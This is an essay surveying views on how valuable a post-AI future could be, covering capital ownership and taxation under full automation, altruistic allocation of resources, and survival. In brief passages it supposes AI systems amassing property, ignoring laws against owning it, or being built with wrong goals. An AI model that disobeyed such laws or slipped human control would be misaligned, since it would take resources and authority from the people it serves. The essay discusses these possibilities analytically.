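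Free people may also fail to choose what is good for them. Altman's own example is social media feeds, which learn what users want in the short term and keep them scrolling, against what they want over the long term. With better technology, people could alter their own desires, or their children's, until mediocre circumstances satisfied them completely. A society that cares only whether people get what they want would have no reason to object to this.

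Differences between theories of wellbeing would also matter more in practice. Today someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who also values knowledge and friendship can both recommend better health care. Once people can design minds, the two would disagree about whether to build a warehouse full of minds that feel only bliss. An easygoing liberal can answer that each person should choose for themselves. That is reasonable for adults choosing their own lives, but less convincing when people are deciding what kinds of minds to create.

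### Whether a low score misdescribes a wonderful world

On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Defenders of the abundance view find this description perverse because it makes a world where quadrillions of people could be living in freedom and joy sound like a near-total failure.

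Moorhouse concedes that measuring a future as a fraction of the best feasible one can wrongly make a low-scoring future seem barren or hollow. He says the joy, freedom and discovery in common-sense utopia would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have achieved so far. He still uses the fraction, because a world can be far better than ours yet fall far short of what was possible.

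The fraction also depends on things that don't affect the lives of the people in that world. With Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of about 4 billion reachable galaxies, the same Milky Way society would score nearly five times as high. The score is best read as a measure of how much more people could have achieved, which matters to someone choosing what to work on now, but it is a poor guide to whether the inhabitants have reason to be glad of their world.

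Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to explain why common-sense utopia seems so close to ideal. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had some particular thing, then get it and find plenty more to want. A civilisation that reached common-sense utopia might likewise notice how much better things could be. This is a reason to distrust the snap judgement that common-sense utopia is close to ideal, but not a decisive one, because wanting more doesn't prove that having more would be a great improvement. Some bounded moral views would support that judgement directly, depending on how they weigh good things against bad ones.

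A person could accept the low score and still prefer steady improvement to a small chance of the best future. Moorhouse has some sympathy with this view. He thinks a plan that maximised the chance of a great future might involve concentrating power and hoping that whoever held it chose well, with harmful results if they didn't. He also accepts that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one. He hopes that, in practice, people who aim at the best futures and people who want to improve ordinary ones will mostly support the same measures, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

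## The view that ownership decides what most people receive

People who hold the ownership view accept that full automation could make the world immensely rich, but they doubt that most people would share in the wealth by default, because most live on wages. If machines do the work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and everyone else depends on what the owners or the government decide to give them.

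The best-known recent argument for this view is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published in December 2025. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated economy.

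### Why accumulating capital used to raise wages

Proponents of this view explain the past with the example of a desert where a small group owns all the oases. Water is scarce, so the owners can charge a lot for it. Each can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water collapses and their combined income falls, while everyone who drinks the water gains.

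Machines have needed workers to run them, so when owners build more machines than workers can easily use, the return on each machine falls and firms compete for workers, which raises wages. Two inputs are *gross complements* if accumulating one of them lowers its share of total income in this way. The evidence that capital and labour have been gross complements is strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that robustly supports this, at least for the United States. Capital's share of income in developed countries has also mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, which would be an odd coincidence if machines could easily replace workers.

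Full automation would make capital and labour gross substitutes, because robots could run the machines. This could be true even if some jobs remained human, as long as machines offered a close enough alternative to each human service that buyers didn't shift their spending to the human version as machine-made goods became plentiful.

A standard formula shows how much depends on this change. Let *K* be the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and *Y* output:

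*Y* = (⅓*K*^ρ + ⅔*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily capital and labour replace each other. It is negative for gross complements and between 0 and 1 for gross substitutes. In a simple example, capital *K* and labour *L* both start at 1, each input earns what it adds to output at the margin, and workers receive two thirds of income. If capital then grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays fixed, labour's share rises to 99.5% when ρ is −1 but falls to 17% when ρ is 0.5.

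In the second case, wages still quadruple, because output rises sixteenfold. If capital grew 10,000-fold, workers would receive only 2% of income, but their wages would be 34 times as high as at the start. Workers can therefore become much richer while their share of income falls, as long as they still have work that adds to output.

The American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that automation could lower it further and still raise average wages, although inequality would grow. The decline is only weak evidence that machines have begun to displace labour in the way Trammell and Patel predict. The economist Matthew Rognlie, cited in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), found that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and firms' price markups.

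Wages could also fall. If machines could do every job for less than it costs to feed a worker, employers would have no reason to pay a living wage. But machines might be more valuable in other uses, which could keep wages from falling that far. Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025) that economic theory alone gives little indication of whether wages would rise or fall.

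### Whether labour's share would fall to zero

The economist Brian Albrecht agrees that automation could greatly raise capital's share, but doubts that it would reach 100%. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) describes two ways it could. Machines could replace people perfectly in every job, or capital could grow without limit while people stayed somewhat useful, as in the formula above.

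The second route requires the return on capital to stay high enough, forever, to cover the value machines lose through wear and obsolescence plus the reward savers want for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year, and savers might want another 3%. An extra dollar of capital would have to produce more than 33 cents a year, however much capital already existed. If the return ever fell below that, people would stop adding to the stock of capital, and capital's share of income might settle at 70% or 80%.

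That hurdle is probably too high, because most of the 30% comes from obsolescence. An old chip loses value when better ones appear, but it does as much computing as before, and the same progress lets the next dollar buy more computing. Albrecht's point about land is stronger, because land could limit returns however good machines become. But then the extra income would go to landowners, and workers would be no better off.

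Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, find that labour's share of income can vanish even if some industries always remain to be automated. Workers can keep moving into those industries, but automation keeps following them as robots get cheaper relative to wages. Labour keeps its share only if customers want more and more of what people still make. If spending patterns settle once everyone is rich enough, there isn't enough of that demand, and labour's share goes to zero.

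A model from October 2026 gives a more exact condition. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe *artificial labour*, meaning AI and robots that work as employees do but that investors can own and multiply. Artificial labour does a fraction β of tasks, and people do the rest. If pay follows what each adds to output at the margin, then for every dollar that artificial labour earns, people earn

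((1 − β)/β) × *a*^θ × (*L*/Λ)^ρ dollars.

Here *L* and Λ are the amounts of human and artificial labour, *a*^θ measures how much AI improves people's work in the tasks they keep, and ρ again measures how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. As β approaches 1, people's share of this income approaches zero unless AI improves their work fast enough to compensate. With 90% of tasks automated, 100 times as much artificial labour as human labour, ρ at 0.5 and no improvement (*a*^θ = 1), people earn about one cent for every dollar that artificial labour earns. They would earn as much as artificial labour only if *a*^θ were 90.

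Bond and Kremens (2023) also study automation that approaches completion without reaching it. Edhan and Hellman say they study how differences in people's access to finance shape who gains.

The jobs that survive automation could pay well. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a job is a bundle of tasks and remains human as long as at least one of them needs a person. Advancing automation reduces both total wages and the number of human jobs, so the average wage in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise. The average wage would then be a poor measure of how most people were doing, because it would leave out everyone who no longer had a job.

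### Why fortunes would grow apart

If everyone owned an equal share of the world's capital, a labour share of zero would do little harm. But ownership is very unequal, especially for the kinds of capital that automation would make more valuable. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to automated production. Company shares would benefit more from automation, but the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%.

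Start-ups may gain the most, and small investors mostly can't buy into them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel suggest the Gini coefficient for income might reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two people own equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half of what he earns. Her fortune grows by 10% a year and his by 5%, so after a century hers is about 105 times as large. Saving like hers would gradually lower returns and raise wages in an economy that needed workers, but it would do neither under full automation.

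Differences in returns compound too. If two owners start with the same amount and reinvest everything, one at 11% and the other at 10%, the first has about 2.5 times as much after a century. Such gaps are realistic, because large investors can hire better managers and buy into private firms. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. AI could narrow the gap by giving small investors good advice, or by making it easier for them to pool their savings.

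Inheritance would matter more if labour earned almost nothing. Today the children of someone who wastes a fortune can earn a living, and some can earn a new fortune. Without income from work, they would have no way to recover. Founders of new firms also displace old money today, but in an automated economy the entrepreneurs might be AI systems owned by people who were already rich. Trammell and Patel expect families to respond by setting up more trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital.

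The same logic applies to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and know-how made their underused labour more productive. Full automation would remove that advantage. Incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person each country started with, except in a few countries with valuable natural resources.

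### Whether unequal ownership would matter, or last

One reason to doubt that wealth is the right thing to measure is that an owner who reinvests everything for a century never spends anything, while an owner who spends some of the returns lives better every year. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports an objection by the economist Tom Holden that only inequality of consumption matters. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousand times what he has now, with no ageing or death, even if other people owned galaxies.

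He does take seriously one worry about unequal wealth, that it can buy political power. The owner who never spends could fund campaigns or buy newspapers whenever she chose. A poorer person might live very well and still depend on her goodwill.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Trammell and Patel assume an implausible world, in which people still own most of the capital and somebody enforces property claims on the scale of galaxies. He thinks their conclusion follows easily from those premises. But if AI systems could own property, compounding would favour them, because they could choose investments better than people and wouldn't need to spend anything on food or housing. Humanity would then be in the position of the owner who spends half. A law barring AI systems from owning property would protect people only as long as the systems obeyed it.

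This objection doesn't refute the economic reasoning, since Trammell and Patel were exploring what would follow if capital drove growth and AI did the work. But it does make shares in AI companies less reliable protection than that reasoning implies. A share's value depends on other people obeying the law, and it could be lost in the same upheaval that made the company rich.

### What redistribution would achieve

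Growiec and colleagues compare the main policy proposals in three scenarios. In the first, AI remains a tool that people must operate. In the second, it fully automates some essential tasks but not others. In both, human work eventually becomes the bottleneck again, so inequality rises for a time and then falls back towards its pre-AI level. The rise may last longer under partial automation. In the third scenario, AI automates every essential task, labour's share of income goes to zero, and inequality depends entirely on who owns physical capital.

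Physical capital here includes chips and robots but excludes AI software. Software can spread almost instantly to any machine that can run it, so in the long run hardware is scarce and software is abundant. Software owners may take a large share of income at first, but their share also goes to zero. A tax on software would therefore raise less and less.

Two of the proposals are *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, and *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for example through a public fund that holds shares in large companies. The table summarises what Growiec and colleagues expect from each policy if the proceeds of each tax go to a basic income. They expect each policy to push inequality in the same direction whether automation is partial or full.

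| Policy | Ownership of capital | Income inequality | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower | People must not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings |
| Tax on capital, chips or robots | Unchanged | Lower | Owners can move capital abroad or hide it |
| Permits to build chips and robots | Unchanged | Lower | Governments must monitor construction closely |
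| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Somewhat lower | Natural resources earn only about 5% of income today |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower | AI systems may use resources without anyone consuming them |
| Tax on AI software | Unchanged | Lower at first, then unchanged | Software's share of income shrinks |

These results show the direction of each effect but not its size, so they can't show how high any tax would need to be. Growiec and colleagues also say that a basic income doesn't affect inequality by itself, because everyone gets the same amount. That is true of the gap in dollars but not of the ratio. If one person has $10,000 and another has $90,000, giving each of them $50,000 cuts the ratio from 9 to about 2.3.

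They favour universal basic capital because it changes who owns capital as well as who receives income. It also grows automatically with the economy, whereas a basic income would need a rule to raise it, and capital owners would have an incentive to lobby against that rule.

Economists who care more about efficiency would choose different taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would rely mainly on consumption taxes during a first stage in which labour earns little but people still do most of the consuming. A constant consumption tax collects from everyone who spends, whether their money came from wages or a fortune, and doesn't encourage people to spend sooner rather than later. A tax on the robots or computing power that firms use would discourage investment. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that an AI model reads and writes, would avoid this if it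 applied only to households' own use of AI.

In their second stage, AI systems produce most of what has value and use a growing share of it for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, so Korinek and Lockwood turn to taxing AI capital directly, including computing power and robots. They compare this to harvesting a growing stock, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of the problem, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. If AI capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, a 4% tax would leave it growing by about 16%, and tax revenue would grow at the same rate. *Future tax policy*, a shorter version of the argument, discloses that Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

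The choice between taxing consumption and taxing capital depends partly on whether the aim is to support living standards or to spread power. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that where capital alone drives growth, a flat consumption tax paid out equally to everyone wouldn't discourage saving. But an owner who reinvested everything for a century would pay no consumption tax in that time, while her share of the economy kept growing. They prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances, and accept that growth would slow.

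Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt the workers it was meant to help. Savers who insist on a 4% return after tax need to earn 8% before tax if the tax rate is 50%. They therefore fund fewer machines until the return rises to 8%, and with fewer machines, each worker produces and earns less. Even if all countries agreed to the tax, savers could still avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it.

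This objection is serious while most people live on wages. But the tax also raises revenue, and workers who receive it can be better off even if their wages fall, as Mowshowitz notes in reply. Under full automation, the main drawback would be slower growth. If capital earns 25% a year and owners reinvest 80% of that, the economy grows by 20% a year. If the government takes a tenth of capital income and people spend it, growth falls to 18%. After fifty years, the economy would be 57% smaller than without the tax, but still nearly 4,000 times its original size. Workers might reasonably want low capital taxes while machines are still raising their wages and higher ones later, if they could trust the government to raise them.

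### Public funds and windfall clauses

A government could instead acquire shares early. Korinek and Lockwood list public wealth funds and universal basic capital among the measures to take before labour loses its value. Such holdings would act as insurance, because they would pay a lot if AI companies became very profitable and little if wages held up.

As with the two fortunes, a public fund loses share to owners who reinvest more of their returns. If both earn 10% a year, and the fund pays out half of its return while private owners reinvest everything, the fund's share of all capital falls by a factor of about 105 in a century. Its payments would still grow about 132-fold, which might satisfy someone who cared only about living standards. To keep its share of ownership, the fund would need new contributions, or private owners would have to spend more.

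Under the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, AI companies would promise in advance to share any exceptionally large profits. A company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by promising, so the promise should be easier to obtain before anyone knows which companies will succeed. In 2026, Korinek and Lockwood still listed windfall clauses among current proposals and described them as voluntary commitments. A company that did make such profits would have a strong motive to reinterpret its promise, and plenty of money for lawyers. The clause would therefore be worth much more as an enforceable contract than as a pledge.

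### How small a levy could be enough

If output per person rose a thousandfold and a government collected 1% of output and divided it equally, each person would receive ten times today's average output per person. More generally, if output per person grows *g*-fold and the government divides a fraction *t* of output equally, each person receives *t* × *g* times today's average. After tenfold growth, for example, paying everyone today's average would take 10% of output.

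The early years would be the hardest. If output had only doubled but most people had already lost their wages, paying everyone half of today's average income would take 25% of output. Governments would have to raise this money while revenue from taxes on wages, their main source, was shrinking. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of output approaches one.

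A tax on capital income also raises more when capital's share of income is larger. According to *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), a payment to everyone is affordable if its cost, as a share of output, is no more than capital's share of income multiplied by the net fraction of capital income that the government collects. If capital earns 40% of income and the government collects 5% of that, it can pay out 2% of output. If capital earned all income, the same 5% would pay for two and a half times as much, even without any growth in output.

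On these figures, everyone could have a decent income without anything close to equality. An owner who paid the 1% levy after thousandfold growth would keep 99% of a far larger fortune. Mowshowitz also thinks a very small tax would be enough, as long as people stayed in control and could enforce it.

### What could stop the money from arriving

Owners could move their capital to avoid taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its taxes, and she reinvests all her returns in the other. If her capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of it as the high-tax country after about eight years. At 100% a year, this would take about seven months. Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, so owners could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space, where no country has the right to tax them.

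Governments have sometimes overcome this problem. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they failed to report American account holders, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel doubt this approach would work as well under full automation. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few people, but a country that attracted most of the world's robots could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

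A consumption tax is less exposed to this threat because it applies where people live and spend. Growiec and colleagues describe one proposal for universal basic capital that would work similarly, basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country. Moving factories abroad would then not reduce what a company owed. This works only while the company wants to sell in that country, which requires people there to have some income.

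If foreigners own the robots and AI systems that a country uses, most of the income may leave before its citizens can share it. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within the country could then fall, because its own rich people would also receive less, but everyone there would be poorer. They treat capital that belongs to autonomous AI systems the same way, since a country's people lose the income whether it goes to foreigners or to machines.

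A thousandfold rise in world output could therefore leave some countries with very little to tax. Natural resources would help only a few of these countries, and not always by much. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example. The 1% levy would reach people in the poorest countries only if someone collected it worldwide and sent most of it across borders, which is far more than governments do now.

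Even within a rich country, voters could lose the power to demand their share. Some economists and political scientists think that democracy spread because industry needed large numbers of workers, who could organise and strike. If so, automation could undermine democracy by making strikes harmless. Robotic armies and police would remove another check, because a ruler would no longer need human soldiers to obey orders. People without capital would then depend on voluntary giving by the rich, or on whoever had seized control of the state.

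Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which may remain widespread after the ability to do useful work has lost its value. They hope societies could find a way to give everyone enough of this power to demand a say without endangering the world. A commenter on their essay gives two good reasons for doubt. A biological weapon threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines, and a state that feared such weapons would have a reason to restrict its population's freedom. A right to vote that rests only on people's ability to start an epidemic therefore seems unlikely to last.

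Workers could lose influence as savers too. Edhan and Hellman use the term *automation breakaway* for the point at which the savings from capital and artificial labour can pay for all further automation. Until then, automation may still need investment financed from workers' wages. In their model, more automation can make breakaway easier to sustain even if it temporarily lowers output, because it shifts income to the owners who fund the next round. Anticipating lower wages, investors may also start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful.

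People who own little therefore have a reason to secure shares or a legal right to payments while employers, investors and governments still need them. Governments can repeal laws passed early, and one that no longer feared its citizens could cancel both their shares and their votes. But a payment everyone already receives would be harder to take away quietly than one that had not yet started.

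## The view that deliberate allocation produces most of the value

A levy that gave everyone a good income could still leave the owners of capital with 99% of a vastly larger economy. On the allocation view, the value of the future depends mainly on how much of that wealth people deliberately spend on making the world good. Such spending might produce most of the value even if it were a small part of the total, because people usually get more of something when they aim for it.

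### Christiano's two pictures

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), compares two ways the future could go well. In one, people who want the best for themselves bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruists use their influence to create a good world. Both could happen at once, so the question is how much of the value each would produce.

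What someone should work on now depends partly on whether most of the value will come from bargaining or from altruism. Someone who expects it to come from bargaining might try to make governments more effective and markets more efficient, or help people understand what really makes them happy. If they expect more from altruism, they might instead try to change what future people care about and make sure altruists are in a position to act.

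Christiano argues that altruists should do at least as much good with their resources, by their own standards, as anyone else does, because if selfish spending did more good, they could copy it. He suspects that they would do many times more, so that altruistic preferences would account for most of the value even if altruists had only 1% of the resources.

One of Christiano's reasons is that self-interested people have little incentive to create as many new lives as they could, or to use resources efficiently to support later generations. He thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, so on his view a comfortable but mostly empty universe is a huge loss.

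Christiano's other reason is that self-interest doesn't ensure that new lives are happy. Nearly all resources might go to machines that experience nothing, or to minds that crave survival and feel no joy. Such minds wouldn't redesign themselves to feel joy, because they don't want it. Things would turn out well without deliberate allocation only if productive minds were necessarily happy, which he finds implausible. He admits that his analysis may not apply for people who think a productive life is valuable in itself.

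These are good reasons to think altruists would do more good than other people, but they don't show that the difference is large enough for 1% to be enough. Christiano describes his answer on this point as "mostly vague hand-waving". But he doesn't expect altruists to have as little as 1%. He thinks patient people will gain influence over time and that most people's wishes for the distant future are fairly benign.

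### Most of the actual value and most of the achievable value

Suppose altruists direct a share *s* of all resources and get *k* times as much value from each unit as other people do. If each undirected unit produces 1 unit of value, the directed part produces *sk* and the rest produces 1 − *s*. The directed part then supplies this fraction of all the value in the world:

*sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

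If *s* is 1%, *k* must exceed 99 for the directed part to supply more than half. At *k* = 1,000, it supplies 91%.

Although the altruists have supplied most of the value, the world as a whole has done badly. Its total value is 10.99, about 1.1% of the 1,000 it would have had if everyone had used their resources as the altruists did. The altruists' own contribution is only 1% of that achievable value.

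| Share directed (*s*) | Value-efficiency ratio (*k*) | Directed part's share of actual value | Actual value as a share of achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 99 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% | 19% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 99% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 10 | 91% | 55% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 99.9% | 50.05% |

The last column equals *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, which falls towards *s* as *k* grows. If the directed part produces more than half of the actual value, the total must be less than 2*s*. Christiano's claim about 1% therefore implies that such a world would achieve less than 2% of its possible value, however effective its altruists were.

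The directed part's share of actual value indicates where extra effort would help. When *s* is 1% and *k* is 1,000, doubling the directed share to 2% raises the total by 91%, while doubling the value of everything else raises it by only 9%. The share of achievable value indicates how much room for improvement remains. Altruists could produce nearly all the good in the world even if the world were far from its best.

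The formula assumes that undirected resources do some good. If they caused suffering instead, a small directed share might not make up for it. For example, if 1% of resources produced 50 units of value per unit of resources and the other 99% produced −1, the average would be −0.49.

The view also assumes that value is linear in resources. If value is bounded instead, a small share of resources could be enough to achieve nearly all of it. Suppose 20 billion galaxies are within reach and altruists control 1% of them, or 200 million. If good use of a single galaxy would bring value close to its ceiling, the altruists would have far more than they needed, unless others did enough harm to cancel out the good.

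MacAskill himself has doubts about the linear view. In a March 2025 online debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, he considered a choice between a certain common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia 20 times the size. On a linear view the gamble has twice the expected value, but he found choosing it problematic. He thought views on which extra resources matter less and less also have serious problems, and said he had no positive view that excited him.

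### Whether altruists would shape the future

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Crawford (2024) breaks Christiano's case for optimism into three premises and disputes them all: people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it, their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, and a future shaped by such people will be good. Crawford doesn't dispute that altruists would use resources much better than other people, so Christiano's claim about 1% could be right even if his optimism is unjustified.

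Crawford starts with a model in which Christiano is right. He calls people who care strongly about the long-term future and roughly share Christiano's values *aligned longtermists*, and people who care mainly about the near term *shorttermists*. Each group's share of the population, *x*ᵢ, changes according to the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *f*ᵢ is the rate at which the group's values spread, and *f̄* is the average rate across the population. A group's share of the population grows if its values spread faster than average. If aligned longtermists start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5 while shorttermists spread at a rate of 1, they make up about 60% of the population after ten steps and eventually approach 100%.

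Crawford writes that with a smaller advantage of 10%, aligned longtermists would go from 1% to 5% within seven steps, but the equation gives about 17 steps if the shorttermists' rate is again 1. Either way, the group that spreads faster eventually predominates, so the dispute is about whether altruists would spread faster and have enough time.

Crawford argues that aligned longtermists have more reason than shorttermists to avoid radical action, because they care about the scale of what could go wrong, know how hard consequences are to predict, and suspect that their own values might change on reflection. Shorttermists may be bolder, and their self-interested actions can have lasting effects. His example is Donald Trump, whom he regards as probably a shorttermist, and whose decision to leave the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects.

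The best reply is that patient people can gain influence without doing anything radical. Someone too cautious to rewrite a constitution can still leave money to heirs or a trust that saves it for 200 years and ends up owning much more than people who spent theirs. But this takes time, and a bolder group might act first. Christiano allowed for this in the comments on his essay, where he said a competitor unable to reason about the future could win in the long run only through some irreversible victory, "like killing everyone else". He also conceded that he hadn't addressed how values might change during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the probability that people would handle that problem above 50% but below 90%.

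Christiano gives several reasons to trust people's long-term wishes. People thinking about the distant future tend to reason in ways that others would praise. They mostly want their values to improve with reflection, and they rarely want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves. Even someone who cares only about her own nation wants a large group of people to flourish, which is not so different from wanting everyone to. Christiano admits his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

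Crawford points out that Nazis, Maoists and religious fundamentalists have cared about the future too. In one version of his model, aligned longtermists start at 1% of the population with a rate of 1.5, and a fanatical group starts at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8. The aligned longtermists' share peaks at just over 20%, when the fanatics make up about half of the population, and then declines.

One fanatical group is unlikely to keep such an advantage forever, as Crawford admits. He gives a counterexample in an appendix. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% of the population each, and aligned longtermists start with 5%. At each step, one fanatical group spreads at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8, with the groups taking turns at the higher rate. The aligned longtermists always spread at 1.5. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than they are, but each fanatical group averages only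 0.92, so the aligned longtermists come to outnumber all of them.

This is the best reply to Crawford's worry about fanatics, because many fanatical movements have grown quickly in a crisis and then collapsed. Crawford considers two other replies. One is that concern for everyone is naturally more appealing than fanaticism, but he answers that fanaticism appeals to frightened people who want a strong group identity. The other is that aligned longtermists are closer to the forefront of technology, but he answers that fanatics could catch up. Influence also doesn't depend only on numbers. Aligned longtermists might gain it by reasoning well and compromising, but a small group of fanatics could seize power. A brief surge of fanaticism could therefore do permanent damage if it came at the wrong time.

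A large directed share isn't enough to ensure a good outcome, because it includes the resources fanatics spend trying to make the world better by their own standards. If aligned longtermists with 1% of resources produced 1,000 units of value per unit of resources, and fanatics with another 1% produced −1,000 per unit, the two would cancel out.

Crawford thinks aligned longtermists could fail even if they had sole influence. They might build AI systems that didn't share their values, or build ones that did and later regret the values they had chosen. Human civilisation might also come into conflict with aliens.

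The obvious reply is that people who care about results and have time to learn can correct many of their mistakes, and have more reason to try than people who don't care. This reply is weaker for mistakes that nobody can reverse, such as building a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. Crawford also asks whether, to be consistent, he should expect fanatics to fail just as often at making the future bad. He answers that the future can go badly in many ways and well in only a few. That is true on a fussy view, but an easygoing liberal needn't accept it.

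Crawford concludes that people have no principled way to give a precise probability to the future being good, because too many unknown factors will interact in complicated ways. He recommends better forecasting and actions that are likely to help under many assumptions, such as limiting fanatics' access to powerful technology. Surveys of people's values and wealth could at least provide a reasonable estimate of each group's influence today.

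Crawford's arguments undermine confident pessimism as much as confident optimism. They also matter less for deciding whether to increase the directed share than for predicting the outcome, because if altruists do good on average, giving them more resources helps whether the future is otherwise good or bad. His most serious objection to the allocation view is therefore that well-meaning people might do harm.

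### How MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the idea

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares a mostly-great future to an aeroplane. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, a great future could be likely even if very few possible futures are great, if people aim for one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are stricter than Christiano about what counts as aiming. They are interested in people who want whatever is actually best and would change course if they learned they were wrong, which philosophers call promoting the good *de dicto*. Someone who would keep paying for hospitals even if she learned that something else mattered far more is directing resources, but she isn't promoting the good in this sense. If a few uses of resources are far better than the rest, she will probably miss them.

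Even people who share a moral theory might disagree about how best to use resources. Two classical utilitarians both want as much happiness as possible, but to agree on how to use a galaxy they would also have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If they disagreed, each might regard the other's galaxy as nearly wasted. Suppose altruists direct 20% of all resources but divide into 20 equal camps, each of which thinks the others' spending is no better than selfish spending. Then *s* is only 1% by any one camp's standards.

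MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore don't expect most people to converge on the right view and act on it. They think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is for some people to do so and then trade with everyone else. If trade works well enough, a minority could get far more than its initial share of the achievable value. A later section examines whether trade would work that well.

The allocation view could seem to justify grabbing power, because if nobody else will ever share your values, almost all the value by your standards depends on what you control. Forethought replies with the example of someone with a billionth of the world's power, who might increase it a hundredfold over a lifetime. If that raised the value of the future from one hundred-millionth to one millionth of what it would be if she had all the power, the gain would be about a millionth. But if people, and perhaps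 even aliens and AI systems, would broadly agree after reflection, she could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by about one part in 100,000, assuming that chance is 80% and the future given survival is worth 10% of the best feasible one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a lifetime's work could do more than that, so she should act mainly as if agreement were possible.

The example shows that cooperation can be worth more than power, but its conclusion depends on how likely agreement is. If she thought agreement had only a one-in-a-million chance, seeking power would be the better choice, unless she had other moral reasons against it.

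### MacAskill's changing estimates

MacAskill has raised his estimate of how much of the achievable value humanity is likely to get. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* moved him closer to 10%, but he lowered his estimate slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after analysing them in more depth.

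MacAskill's latest range is close to what Christiano expected in 2013. Christiano guessed that if people bargained successfully, their combined long-term wishes would produce a future perhaps 10 times worse than his own values would, and probably not 1,000 times worse. MacAskill, however, uses the best feasible future as his standard.

An expected value of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future and a 93% chance of a worthless one. It could also mean a guaranteed future in which altruists put 7% of resources to the best use and the rest produce nothing of value.

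The change matters for deciding what to work on. With an 80% chance of survival, perfecting the future would do 396 times as much good as removing all risk to survival if a surviving future is worth 1% of the best possible one, but 36 times as much if it is worth 10%. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, adds that raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. The same is true of a 25% relative improvement from any starting value. But he thinks improving the future is probably harder to make progress on than reducing the risks to survival, so he isn't confident it deserves higher priority.

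## The view that survival and human control settle the outcome

People who hold the survival view think almost every likely future is either nearly worthless or close to the best possible, depending on whether humanity avoids extinction and keeps control of its AI systems. They think a civilisation that survives would usually achieve nearly all of what it could, whereas MacAskill expects it to achieve no more than about a tenth on average.

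### Bostrom's rule

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that extinction would be far worse than a delay in settling space, because a delay loses only some of the reachable galaxies, while extinction loses all of them. He concluded that utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk should make survival "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes this line and then argues against it.

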